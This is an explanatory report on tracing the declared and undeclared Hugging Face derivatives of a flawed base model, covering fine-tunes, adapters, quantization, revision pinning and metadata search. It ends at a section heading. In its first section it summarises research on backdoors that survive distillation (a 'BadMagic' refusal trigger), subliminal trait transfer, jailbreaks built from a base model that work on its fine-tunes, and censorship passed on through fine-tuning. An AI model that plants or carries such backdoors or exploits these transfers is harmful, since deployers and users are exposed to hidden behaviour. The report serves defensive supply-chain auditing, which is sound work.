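# Finding the declared and undeclared derivatives affected by a flawed base model

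## What a base model passes on, and which derivatives count as affected

A base model is a trained AI model that other developers use as the starting point for their own. Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so most developers adapt one published by a company such as Meta, Alibaba or IBM, then release or deploy the result, which is called a derivative. If the base model has a flaw, many of its derivatives may have it too. Software has a similar problem when a common library has a bug, but package managers record which libraries a program uses. There is no equally reliable record of which model another model came from.

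Developers who build on a base model mainly reuse its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. It comes with smaller files that derivatives usually reuse too: a configuration file that describes the architecture, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model processes, and often a prompt template that wraps a user's message in the markers used in training.

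Developers exchange the files on hubs, public sites that host models and their descriptions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Each model has machine-readable metadata (license, language, downloads), and 67% have a model card, a document on the model's use, performance and risks. A metadata tag can name the model's parent, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees. The tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 held 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 were direct children of the base, so a check of direct children alone would have missed the other 128, which all descended from two of those 18.

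### How derivatives are made

A full fine-tune continues training the parent's weights on new examples. This changes each weight matrix W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is usually small. *Inherited Weights* (2026), a study of language models for the Global South, notes that common practice changes only a small fraction of the information in the parameters. Continued pretraining is the same operation with far more raw text.

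An adapter leaves the weight matrix W unchanged and adds a small trained part. In LoRA, a widely used type, that part is the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 contains about 65,000. The developer can upload just the adapter, which is useless without the base model, or merge it into the base weights and upload a whole model that looks like any other fine-tune.

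Quantization rounds the weights. A simple 4-bit scheme replaces each weight with one of 16 levels multiplied by a scale factor shared across a block of weights. This shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its 16-bit size. Format conversion rewrites the same numbers in another file type. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers, often with some retraining to repair the damage. A merge combines two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging their weights, so it has more than one parent.

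Distillation differs from all of these because it trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, so the teacher's weights need not be passed on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the possible next tokens at every position. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher has written, without the teacher's probabilities. A distilled model can therefore descend from two models, one that supplied its initial weights and another whose outputs it was trained on. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made small versions of its reasoning model R1 by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had written.

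### Kinds of flaw

Whether a flaw survives these operations depends first on where it is stored. A planted backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, is stored in the weights. Mansurov and colleagues trained a Gemma model to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic", and it refused all such requests but only 2% of the same requests without the word. Memorized private data, such as a phone number from a scraped web page, is also stored in the weights, and *Inherited Weights* counts extractable training data among the things a derivative inherits. Weakness to certain attacks is in the weights too. *One Leak Away* (2025) showed that an attacker with access to only the published base model can use it to write jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) that work on its fine-tuned descendants.

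A tokenizer or prompt template is stored in a file separate from the weights, so a faulty one spreads when developers copy the file. Cisco, the network-equipment company, notes in its 2026 announcement of a model-tracing tool that StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer although neither model descends from the other. A defect in that tokenizer would affect both. A template that drops a developer's safety instructions would also affect anyone who copied it, but replacing the file would fix the problem without retraining.

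Unsafe loading code is a flaw of the file format. Many older checkpoints use pickle, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when a program opens the file. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for this and related threats. Those models had 419 declared children, of which 43 were flagged. Of the flagged models, 3,765 named a parent, and only 57 of those had a flagged parent. This is probably because fine-tuning writes a new file. The developer may keep the risky format, but code hidden in the parent's file does not carry over unless someone copies that file. The count of 43 is probably too low, however. Of 24 fine-tunes of one flagged sentiment classifier, most had never been scanned, and only four had moved to safetensors, a format that stores numbers without executable code.

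### Descent and being affected

Whether a model descends from the flawed one and whether it still has the flaw are therefore separate questions. Either can be true without the other, as happened with DeepSeek's R1. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on topics sensitive in China that R1 censors, mostly by skipping its reasoning and giving a stock answer praising the government. The search company Perplexity had retrained R1 on a dataset of 40,000 prompts to remove this behavior and released the result as R1-1776. That model descends directly from R1, but it censored none of the 10,030 prompts.

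Naseh and colleagues then fine-tuned a Qwen model, which has no weights from R1, on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The fine-tuned model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so routine benchmarks would not have raised suspicion. DeepSeek's own distilled models, which were trained on about 800,000 samples, censored their answers to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. Training on a flawed model's output passes on the flaw when the output shows it, and DeepSeek's samples apparently contained little censorship.

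A clean result for one derivative does not extend to copies of it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that quantization alone could change what Perplexity's model censored, enough to undermine the claim that the censorship was gone. Later training can also matter more than the base. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared the questions on which models from the same base give in to pressure from a user. A model's own late training checkpoint predicted these questions best, and the base predicted them least well. However, the base was sometimes a strong predictor for five models trained by reinforcement learning directly from it. The evidence for inheritance is much better for jailbreaks than for a tendency to give in to pressure, though both may look like weaknesses of the base.

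### Cisco's definition of provenance

Cisco published a Model Provenance Constitution in 2026 because reviewers were labelling the same pair of models "related" or "independent" with equally defensible reasons. It defines provenance as "the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights". Two models share provenance only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. A link in the chain can be

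- training that starts from the other model's checkpoint,
- distillation from a teacher,
- a mechanical change such as quantization, pruning, merging or format conversion,
- an exact copy.

Any sequence of such links also counts, so a quantized merge of a fine-tune still descends from the original base. Models that share only an architecture, a tokenizer or training data are independent under this definition. So are Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, although Meta released them as one family. Cisco excludes mere resemblance because counting it would make every model of a common design a suspected derivative and cause too many false alarms in audits.

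The boundary is hardest to defend where one model generates another's training data. In *Models don't have passports*, a joint study by Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) count formal distillation as a provenance link but write that training on synthetic data alone "currently is not" one. Yet sequence distillation is training on text that another model generated, and Naseh's Qwen model could fall on either side. Cisco describes synthetic-data pipelines as an open area that it expects to revisit.

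For some backdoors, it is roughly right to count students trained on a teacher's probabilities as affected and students trained on its sampled text as unaffected. In experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, students that learned from a backdoored teacher's probabilities refused 20% of triggered prompts on average, and 85.5% in the worst case, where the trigger consisted of words common in the distillation text. Students that learned from the teacher's sampled text refused 1.7%, no more than models that had not learned from the teacher at all. This is because the ordinary text a teacher writes rarely reveals how it would respond to the trigger. An attacker may still be able to pass on a backdoor through sampled text, since Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier work that designed triggers to survive this kind of training.

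Broader traits can also pass through text. The same study fine-tuned teachers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had them write only sequences of numbers. A small Qwen student trained on those numbers rose from 50.0% to 56.3% on the test, while one trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers fell to 47.4%. On the harder GPQA test, the first student's advantage over the second was 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198, and most of the experiments were run only once. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found a similar effect with paraphrases. A teacher instructed to love a certain animal reworded texts on other subjects, and training on them raised a student's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect persisted even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) also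 found that the choice of generating model affects which traits reach the student.

Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it is unclear how often it happens outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the LoRA adapter method and describes students as picking up the trait only "sometimes". The original experiments also required teacher and student to share a base model, which would largely limit the risk to related models. But Naseh's result does not depend on a hidden signal, because the censored answers were visible in the training data. If a flaw shows in ordinary output, a search that stops at Cisco's boundary will miss affected models, so it should also include known users of the flawed model's text. Chang and colleagues similarly argue that rules on inherited vulnerabilities should consider training dependencies and behavior as well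 as weights. They add that lineage shows how a flaw might persist but does not prove that it did.

### What a search has to find, and how to score it

Derivatives by weight fall into three groups according to what their publishers disclose. A declared derivative names its parent in its metadata. An undeclared derivative names no parent or the wrong one. Cisco notes that hubs often do not verify these statements, so a publisher can describe a modified copy as "trained from scratch". An off-hub derivative is not on any public hub and may be a company's private fine-tune or part of a product. Cisco's example is Composer 2, a model from the code-editor company Cursor that was partly built on the open model Kimi 2.5. Metadata can identify declared derivatives, except where tags are missing. Finding undeclared derivatives requires tests on weights or outputs, and finding off-hub derivatives requires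 other kinds of evidence.

Every such test makes mistakes, and three numbers describe them. Suppose a hub has 1,000 models, of which 50 descend from the flawed base, and a test lists 60 models as descendants, 45 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of listed models that are descendants, is 45 of 60, or 75%. Its recall, the share of descendants that it lists, is 45 of 50, or 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of unrelated models that it lists, is 15 of 950, or 1.6%.

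Even with a low false-positive rate, a large search can return mostly unrelated models. If the hub has a million models and 500 true descendants, the same test finds 450 of them along with nearly 15,800 unrelated models, so precision drops below 3%. The scores also depend on whether the search is for all descendants or only the affected ones. If only 20 of the 45 descendants in the small example still carry the flaw, the list's precision is 75% for finding descendants and 33% for finding affected models.

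The right balance between false positives and missed models depends on what the list is for. Cisco calls two models independent when the evidence is ambiguous, reasoning that a false accusation does immediate harm while later checks will catch a missed link. That rule suits a licensing dispute. In a search for a dangerous flaw, a false positive may lead to only one more test, provided nobody publicly names the model before testing it, whereas a missed model stays in use with the flaw in it.

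## Identifying the exact revision and files that carry the flaw

A disclosure usually names a model, but the publisher can replace the files under that name at any time. The search therefore needs to start from the specific files that contain the flaw and the revisions in which they contain it.

### How a repository keeps its history

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files whose history it records with the version-control system Git. Every time the publisher uploads a change, Git creates a commit, which records all the files at that moment. Git identifies each file and commit by a hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if even one byte changes.

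Lecture slides from UT Austin show that each commit points to a list pairing every filename with the hash of that file's contents. A file that stays the same from one commit to the next has the same hash in both lists, so an investigator can see which files changed without downloading the model.

A branch is a movable label for a commit. The default branch on Hugging Face is "main". Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a cache layout in which "main" is a text file containing only the 40-character hash of the branch's current commit. Publishers can also attach tags such as "v1.0" to a commit and move them later, so only the commit hash always refers to the same files.

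To find the flawed revisions, an investigator lists the commits, sets aside those that changed only documentation, and tests the rest for the flaw. A large model's weights fill several files, so the investigator also checks which weights are in the files each commit changed. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes an index that maps each tensor (a named block of weights) to its file. In its example, the input embeddings are in the first of six files and the output layer is in the last, so a commit that changed only the last file left the embeddings unchanged.

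A changed file hash does not prove that the weights changed, because saving the same numbers in another format or splitting them differently across files also produces new hashes. When hashes differ, the investigator has to compare the tensors themselves. Saving the flawed files and their hashes at the start is also sensible, since a publisher can delete a repository or rewrite its history.

### Why a declared parent is only a name

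The "base_model" tag names a derivative's parent but does not normally identify a commit. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the field takes the parent's identifier on the hub, such as "HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta", or a list of identifiers for a merge. The page describes no field for the parent's revision. Two derivatives with the same tag may therefore contain weights from different revisions of the same repository.

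Developers often do not choose a revision, in which case Hugging Face's download library fetches the latest version from "main". To get another version, a developer can set the "revision" parameter to a branch, a tag, a pull request (a proposed change) or a commit hash. Setting it to a commit hash is called pinning. Hugging Face recommends pinning for models that come with their own Python code, because the code may change after the developer has checked it.

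Rule B615 in Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security mistakes, flags any download from the hub that doesn't specify a commit hash, even if it specifies the branch "main" or the tag "v1.0.0", because an attacker could make an existing branch or tag point to malicious files.

The developer's computer may still hold a record of the revision. *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a forum explanation, describes how Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, works out the commit hash while loading a model and passes it between loading steps. A training script could save that hash. Hugging Face also describes how the download cache keeps a separate folder for each commit, so a developer who still has the cache can check which revisions it contains. If it contains two, only the training records can show which one the developer used.

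Recording only a name also makes the lineage depend on who controls that name. Base models sometimes disappear from the hub. If another user obtained a deleted repository's name, existing tags would lead to that user's files, and an investigator could compare derivatives with a model they never came from. Any program that loaded the base by name would download the new files. A pinned commit hash would prevent this, because the new repository would not contain that commit and the download would fail. A parent repository created after its declared children is a warning sign, although an honest publisher who deleted and re-uploaded a model would leave the same trace.

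### How often publishers change their models

In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models are updated after their initial upload. They followed the 1.82 million models on Hugging Face through 17 weekly snapshots from March to July 2025. They counted a model as updated if it had a later commit that changed more than documentation and whose title contained a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix". By this rule, 145,445 models (8.0%) had been updated.

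Base models changed more often than that average suggests. The hub had 49,648 models with declared children, and 13,666 of them, more than a quarter, were updated within about four months.

The count is only a rough guide to changes in weights. A commit titled "Update config" would count even if the weights stayed the same, and one that replaced the weights under an uninformative title might be missed. Chen and colleagues also cite Castaño and colleagues, who found that most commits concerned training infrastructure, generated files or metadata. The share of models whose weights changed may be well below 8%.

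Only 1,899 repositories, about 0.1% of the total, used the metadata field that points users to a newer version of a model. Chen and colleagues call this field "newer_version", but it is "new_version" in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. According to the documentation, when a publisher adds the field to the older model's card, that model's page shows a banner linking to the update.

Chen and colleagues treat the gap between the two numbers as evidence that publishers rarely announce updates. The comparison is not quite fair, because the field links one repository to another, and a publisher who replaces files in the same repository has nothing to link to. But this limitation makes tracing harder, since even if every publisher used the field, someone would still have to read the commit history to find these replacements.

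### Which derivatives inherit which flaw

Once the investigator knows which file contains the flaw, they can work out which kinds of derivative could have received it. The table covers the usual cases. "Loading code" means Python code that a publisher supplies with the model.

| Kind of derivative | Flaw in the weights | Faulty tokenizer | Faulty prompt template | Unsafe loading code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
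| Full fine-tune | In its own copy, though training may weaken the flaw | If the developer copied the file, as is usual | Unless the developer wrote a new one | If the developer copied the code or the configuration points to it |
| Adapter uploaded alone | Depends on the base revision loaded at run time | From the loaded base, unless the upload has its own | From the loaded base, unless the upload has its own | Depends on the base revision loaded at run time |
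| Quantized or converted copy | In its own copy, possibly altered by rounding | Usually | Usually | Only if the new format still uses the code |
| Merge | Possibly, mixed with the other parents' weights | If the developer took the file from the flawed parent | If the developer took the file from the flawed parent | If the developer took the code from the flawed parent |
| Distilled student | Only if the student started from the flawed weights, though behavior can pass through the training text | Only if the developer copied the file | Only if the developer copied the file | Only if the developer copied the code |

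An entry in the table shows only how the flaw could have reached a derivative. Finding out whether the derivative still has it requires a test.

A tokenizer or template is easier to check than weights. The file is small and developers often copy it unchanged, so a matching hash shows that the derivative has the faulty version. The lack of a match is weaker evidence, because a developer may have reformatted the file without fixing the fault, and GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, stores the tokenizer and template in the same file as the weights.

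Some loading flaws are in the software that runs models. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosures, describes one in versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 of the Transformers library. The library could write an attacker's Python files to a user's disk before it asked for permission to trust remote code. Exposure depends on the installed version of the library, so searching for installations of those versions will find the affected users, whereas tracing a model's descendants will not.

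### Why adapters follow the base

Of the derivatives in the table, only an adapter's exposure can change while its own files stay the same, because an adapter needs the base's weights each time it runs. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that PEFT, the company's adapter library, reads the base's name from the adapter's configuration file, loads that base, and then adds the adapter.

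The configuration file also has a "revision" field for the base model. If the developer does not set it, the saved adapter will load the base from "main", according to Hugging Face's PEFT documentation. The configuration file of one published adapter for the small language model SmolLM lists the base repository but leaves the revision empty.

Developers can leave this field empty without meaning to. Hugging Face's code for creating an adapter copies the base's name into the configuration automatically, but it changes the revision field only if the developer passes a revision at that step. A developer may therefore pin the base to a commit when loading it for training, forget to repeat the commit when creating the adapter, and publish an adapter that loads whatever is on "main". An empty field also doesn't show which revision the developer trained on.

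Pinning an adapter to a specific revision does not pin its base model. A test for PEFT loads an adapter at its own tag, "v1.2.3", and checks that the base model's revision is still empty. An investigator who asks a company which version of an adapter it uses should also ask which commit of the base model it loads.

A full fine-tune, by contrast, contains a complete set of weights, so later changes to the base don't affect it. Replacing a flawed base on "main" repairs adapters that load from there, but every full fine-tune made from the flawed revision needs its own repair. So does an adapter that its developer has merged into the base weights and uploaded as a whole model.

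### An example with three commits and four derivatives

Suppose a company publishes a model called Heron-7B, which is invented for this example. The first commit, on 10 March, is clean. On 14 April the company replaces the weights with a version that contains a backdoor, and on 9 June it replaces them again with a repaired version. The tokenizer stays the same throughout. Four derivatives name Heron-7B as their parent:

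| Derivative | Kind | Uploaded | Base revisions that the date allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adapter with no base revision set | 25 March | Any, depending on when it runs |
| B | Full fine-tune | 2 April | March |
| C | Adapter merged into the base | 20 May | March or April |
| D | 4-bit quantization | 25 June | March, April or June |

For B, the date is enough, because weights uploaded on 2 April cannot come from a commit made 12 days later unless the company had already shared that commit's weights privately. The investigator should still check the commit that added B's current weights, because B's developer may have replaced the original files after April, which would not change the repository's creation date.

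Hugging Face's creation dates can't show the order in which models created before 2 March 2022 appeared. The site began recording creation dates that day, and Laufer and colleagues found that every earlier model carries that date. A parent and child that both show it could have appeared years apart. Their commit histories may contain earlier dates, but Git can take those from the uploader's computer, whose clock may be wrong.

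The flawed version was on "main" when C's developer uploaded C, which suggests that C is affected, but the developer may have started from an older copy. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the download library fetches a changed file when a program requests the latest version, and keeps the previous file. A program that requested the latest version in May would have received the April weights, while one that pinned the March commit or loaded a saved folder would not.

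C's weights can show which revision it came from. Many adapters change only some of a model's matrices. The SmolLM adapter, for example, changes two kinds of matrix in the attention layers. If C's adapter did the same, merging it left all the other tensors as they were in the base. If those tensors match the March commit exactly and differ from the April one, C came from the clean revision. The comparison works only for tensors that the April commit changed, and the investigator must first store both models at the same precision. C's tokenizer could not distinguish the three commits because it would match all of them.

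D may contain the flawed weights even though its developer uploaded it 16 days after the repair. Quantization changed the numbers in every matrix it was applied to, so the investigator cannot search those matrices for the original values. Instead, the investigator can quantize all three revisions of Heron-7B with the program and settings that D's developer used. If the result from the April commit matches D and the others do not, D contains the flawed weights. Some quantization methods use sample text to decide how to round, in which case the investigator would need the same text to reproduce the file.

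If D had been a full fine-tune that changed every tensor, the investigator would find no exact match and could only measure which revision D's weights are closest to. Three revisions of one model may be nearly the same distance from D.

A is the oldest of the four, and its developer trained it before the backdoor existed. But anyone who loaded it with the default settings between 14 April and 9 June ran it on the flawed base. It now loads the repaired base by default, but a server that started in May may still have the April weights in memory, and a user who pinned the April commit will keep loading them. A's entry on a list of affected models should therefore include the April commit hash, so that users can check which base they are running.

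## Listing the declared descendants from hub metadata

An investigator can use the metadata Hugging Face publishes to list a flawed model's declared derivatives without downloading any weights. The search works the same way whether the flawed model is an original base model or a fine-tune that others have built on.

### How Hugging Face builds a model tree

A publisher declares a parent in the "base_model" field at the top of the model card. Hugging Face notes that many software libraries add metadata automatically when they upload a model, so the publisher may not have typed the name. The site uses the field to show the parent on the child's page and to let users look up a model's children, and these links form a model tree.

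Each link has one of four types: fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge. A publisher can state the type in another field, "base_model_relation". If the publisher leaves that field out, the site infers the type, but its documentation does not explain how.

The site also turns the declaration into tags that a program can search. For example, a quantized copy of the language model MiniMax-M2.5 has the tags "base_model:MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-M2.5" and "base_model:quantized:MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-M2.5". Searching for the first tag finds children of every type, while searching for the second finds only quantizations. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) used web pages filtered by tags of the second kind to recover links between models that were not available through the site's API.

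The plain tag is safer for tracing a flaw because the types can be misleading. There is no type for format conversion, and Chen and colleagues found a converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B tagged as a fine-tune. "Merge" can also cover models that combine others without blending their weights. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of several models, including Google's image encoder SigLIP 2 and the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nobody can average the weights of two such different networks, so Eagle presumably contains them as separate parts. A flaw in the Qwen model could then have reached Eagle without being diluted by averaging.

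### The search as an algorithm

To find the descendants, an investigator can use breadth-first search, which visits a graph one generation at a time. Rahman and colleagues used it to find everything downstream of a chosen model. Adapted to a flaw, the procedure is:

1. Put the flawed repository in a queue and in a set of visited models.
2. Take the first model off the queue and fetch every model that names it as a parent.
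3. For each child, save the parent's name, the child's name, the type of link, the child's creation date and current commit hash, and the date of the search.
4. If the child is not in the visited set, add it to the set and to the end of the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then save the full metadata as a snapshot.

The visited set stops the search from running forever when metadata contains a loop. Some models name themselves as their parent, and Wei and colleagues removed such links from their data. The order of steps 3 and 4 matters for merges. If the program skipped already visited children before it saved their links, a merge's record would show only one of its parents.

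The creation date in step 3 is the date the child's repository was created. A publisher can add the parent's name months after uploading the model, and only the model card's commit history shows when the name was added.

The Granite 3.1 tree that Laufer and colleagues drew illustrates the search. The first request returns the base model's 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. The program then queries each child. Sixteen have no children, and the other two, both fine-tunes, lead to the rest of the tree, most of it through one of them. The search ends after querying all 147 models, including the base. It saves 146 links, one for each derivative, because this tree contains no merges.

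A search that skips quantizations in later rounds would miss everything made from them. None of the Granite quantizations had children, but developers often train adapters on quantized copies to save memory. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report in which the third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized models and others prepared for fine-tuning.

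The search should follow links only from parent to child. If it also went from a merged model up to its other parents, it would soon reach unrelated families. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, following links in both directions connects 299,490 models into one group. That group includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, none of which descends from the others.

### Complications in practice

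Laufer and colleagues found that the API returned at most 1,000 models at a time, so they had to request the list page by page. A program that read only the first page for Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, would find 1,000 of the model's 32,497 direct children.

For a large family, downloading the whole hub's metadata and searching the local copy is quicker. Querying every model in a family of 13,725 takes at least 13,725 requests, while listing all 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues studied takes about 1,860 pages. Their dataset took up roughly 500 megabytes without model cards and 10 gigabytes with them. A local copy also lets the investigator repeat the search on the same data later.

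The copy soon becomes outdated. Rahman and colleagues counted 80,703 new models between 25 June and 15 July 2025, or more than 3,800 a day. They updated their graph daily by comparing the list of model names with the previous day's and fetching metadata only for the differences. This is efficient, but it misses parents that publishers add to existing models' cards. An investigator can catch those changes by also fetching metadata for models with a new "last modified" date.

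Gated repositories, which require users to request access before downloading files, are less of a problem for the search than for later tests. Meta gates its Llama models, but *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), which maps the hub's models, still includes their tags and dates in its data.

Renaming a repository can split its descendants between the old and new names. The AI company Cohere's models appear under the account CohereForAI in the Model Atlas data, which ends in March 2025, and under CohereLabs in the data that Chen and colleagues collected that June. Matching the two datasets by name would treat one model as two, and children whose metadata still lists the old name could be missed. The search should therefore cover every name the flawed repository has had. Renaming leaves the commits unchanged, so a matching commit hash can confirm that two names refer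 to the same files.

If a publisher deletes a fine-tune of the flawed base, a search that starts at the base won't reach the fine-tune's children. They may still name the fine-tune, but its link to the base is gone. Chen and colleagues found that publishers deleted an average of 127 models with children every week, which left 528 downstream models untraceable. Older snapshots can restore these links, so marking deleted models in the graph is better than removing them.

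Models with several parents can also distort the order of generations. One merge in the data from Chen and colleagues, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, lists 65 parents. A quantized copy also lists 65, probably because its publisher copied the merge's model card instead of naming the merge as the parent. The search would still find the copy but would list it as the merge's sibling instead of its child. The number of links from the base to a derivative is therefore only a rough guide to how many times developers have modified the weights.

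### The size and shape of the declared families

Chen and colleagues' snapshot of 25 June 2025 contains 1,817,398 models, of which 540,838 are declared derivatives. Fine-tunes and adapters together make up 79.0% of the derivatives, quantizations 18.6% and merges 2.4%. The study also reports 540,838 links, but the real number must be higher because a merge has at least two parents. Of all models in the snapshot, 68.9% have no declared parent or child, although some of them are undeclared derivatives.

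The connected models form 25,184 clusters, each made up of a model with no declared parent and all its descendants. Of these, 80.2% contain five models or fewer, so for most flawed base models an investigator could check the whole list by hand. Only 117 clusters contain more than 1,000 models, but they include the bases that developers use most, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose cluster has 13,725.

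At least 9,700 models in that cluster, or more than 70%, are grandchildren or more distant descendants of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B is not among the ten models with the most direct children, and the tenth has 3,997, so it can have no more than that.

Of the 49,648 models with children, 25,184 are the roots of clusters and the other 24,464 are themselves derivatives. Only 4.5% of all derivatives have children, but a flaw introduced in one of these could also affect its descendants.

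A merge belongs to the cluster of every root it descends from, so adding up cluster sizes would overstate how many models two flaws affect. At an average of 29 models each, the cluster sizes add up to about 730,000, but only 566,022 models have any declared link. An investigator tracing flaws in two bases should combine the lists and remove duplicates.

Chen and colleagues also counted chains, the paths from a root down to a model with no children. They found 1,008,871 chains, with an average length of 6, and 5.9% had more than 15 links. These figures overstate how far the typical derivative is from its root, because one merge can add many long paths without adding many models.

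The longest chain has 40 links and runs from Cohere's Command R to a model called command-r-1-layer. The metadata lists every link as a fine-tune. However, Command R has 40 layers, and the last model's name suggests that only one is left, so someone probably removed the others one at a time. Whether a flaw in Command R survived each link would depend mainly on which layers the flaw needed, and the declared link type doesn't indicate that.

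### Do bulk uploads explain the largest clusters?

Qwen1.5-0.5B had the largest cluster in June 2025, with 32,554 models. Chen and colleagues attribute its popularity to its small size and strong general capabilities, but they did not examine who uploaded the derivatives. Two features of the cluster suggest that automated uploads may be a better explanation.

Nearly all the derivatives, 32,497 of them, are direct children. The cluster had also almost stopped growing, as this comparison over 17 weeks shows:

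| Root of the cluster | Models on 12 March 2025 | Models on 2 July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,535 | 32,560 | +25 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,653 | 30,621 | −32 |
| Gemma-2B | 23,896 | 23,885 | −11 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 22,725 | 32,796 | +10,071 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,919 | 13,875 | +2,956 |
| DistilBERT | 8,285 | 9,573 | +1,288 |

The growth figures are stronger evidence than the share of direct children, because the image generator FLUX.1-dev also has almost only direct children, but its cluster grew by 44%. Age doesn't explain why the Qwen1.5 and Gemma clusters stopped growing, since the much older text model DistilBERT still gained more than a thousand derivatives. A large burst of uploads that ended before March 2025 would explain both why these two clusters stopped growing and why they have almost only direct children.

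Some accounts upload models in bulk. The Hugging Face account silent666 has 562 models, with names such as "task-1-microsoft-Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct" that combine a task number with the name of the base. Its recent uploads derive from Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 models, so they do not explain the Qwen1.5 clusters.

Anyone could test the bulk-upload explanation with the Model Atlas data, which includes each model's author and creation date. If most of the children of Qwen1.5-0.5B came from a few accounts or were created within a few days, the explanation is probably right. If thousands of accounts uploaded one or two models each, the number of children would need another explanation, such as a course or competition in which participants were told to start from the same base.

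Bulk uploads still belong on the list of descendants, since an adapter uploaded by a script loads the same flawed base as any other. Grouping them by account and date helps the investigator decide what to test first. If one account made 5,000 adapters with the same script, the investigator would probably learn more about the flaw by testing a sample of them than by testing 5,000 in the order the search found them.

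### Ready-made graphs and newer counts

Several research groups have already collected this metadata. The table lists what each dataset could add to a search.

| Data | Snapshot | Size | Use in a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Atlas | March 2025 | 1.1 million models | Recovering deleted models and old names |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 June 2025 | 1.82 million models, including 540,838 derivatives | Checking the size of a family |
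| HuggingGraph | 30 June 2025 | 305,636 derivatives and 68,634 datasets | Tracing flaws that came from a training dataset |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million models and 1.25 million model cards | Searching the text of model cards |
| Wei and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 2.56 million models, including 653,042 derivatives | Checking for more recent derivatives |

The datasets differ by more than their collection dates can explain. Chen and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues collected theirs only five days apart and found similar numbers of quantizations (100,564 and 98,143) and merges (12,799 and 13,028). But Chen and colleagues found 427,475 fine-tunes and adapters, while Rahman and colleagues found 194,465. The cause of this gap is unclear, so HuggingGraph's list of a model's fine-tunes and adapters may be far from complete.

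HuggingGraph also links models to the datasets used to train them, so an investigator could start from a poisoned dataset instead of a flawed model. Rahman and colleagues searched model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" when structured metadata was missing.

Wei and colleagues looked for a model's parent first in its tags, then in the base name given in an adapter's configuration file, and then in the model card's own fields. An investigator could reuse this order and record where each link came from. However, Wei and colleagues also removed links whose type they could not determine, which suits a study of innovation better than a search for a flaw. The Model Atlas, for example, lists Llama-3.2-3B as the parent of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but with an unknown link type. Dropping that link would remove the Instruct model and everything made from it from the list of descendants,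 except models with another path to the base.

The Model Atlas has a simpler problem. Some models, including FLUX.1-schnell, appear in it twice, so the investigator should remove duplicates before counting.

The *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer*, an online tool, gives a quick estimate by counting a model's direct and indirect descendants from the "base_model" tag. It stops after 10 rounds, so it can miss the most distant ones.

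All these graphs are too old to use as a current list. The hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million public models in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report. The later figure is about 400,000 more than Wei and colleagues had in February. Constellation Research quotes the report's counts of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models.

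Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the Qwen family had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's number. Alibaba may be including models on other platforms or defining a derivative more broadly.

Even the lower figure may depend heavily on the suspected bulk uploads. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B together had 63,077 direct children in June 2025. If most of those are still on the hub, these two small models account for about two fifths of the Qwen derivatives Hugging Face counted.

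## How much the declared family tree leaves out

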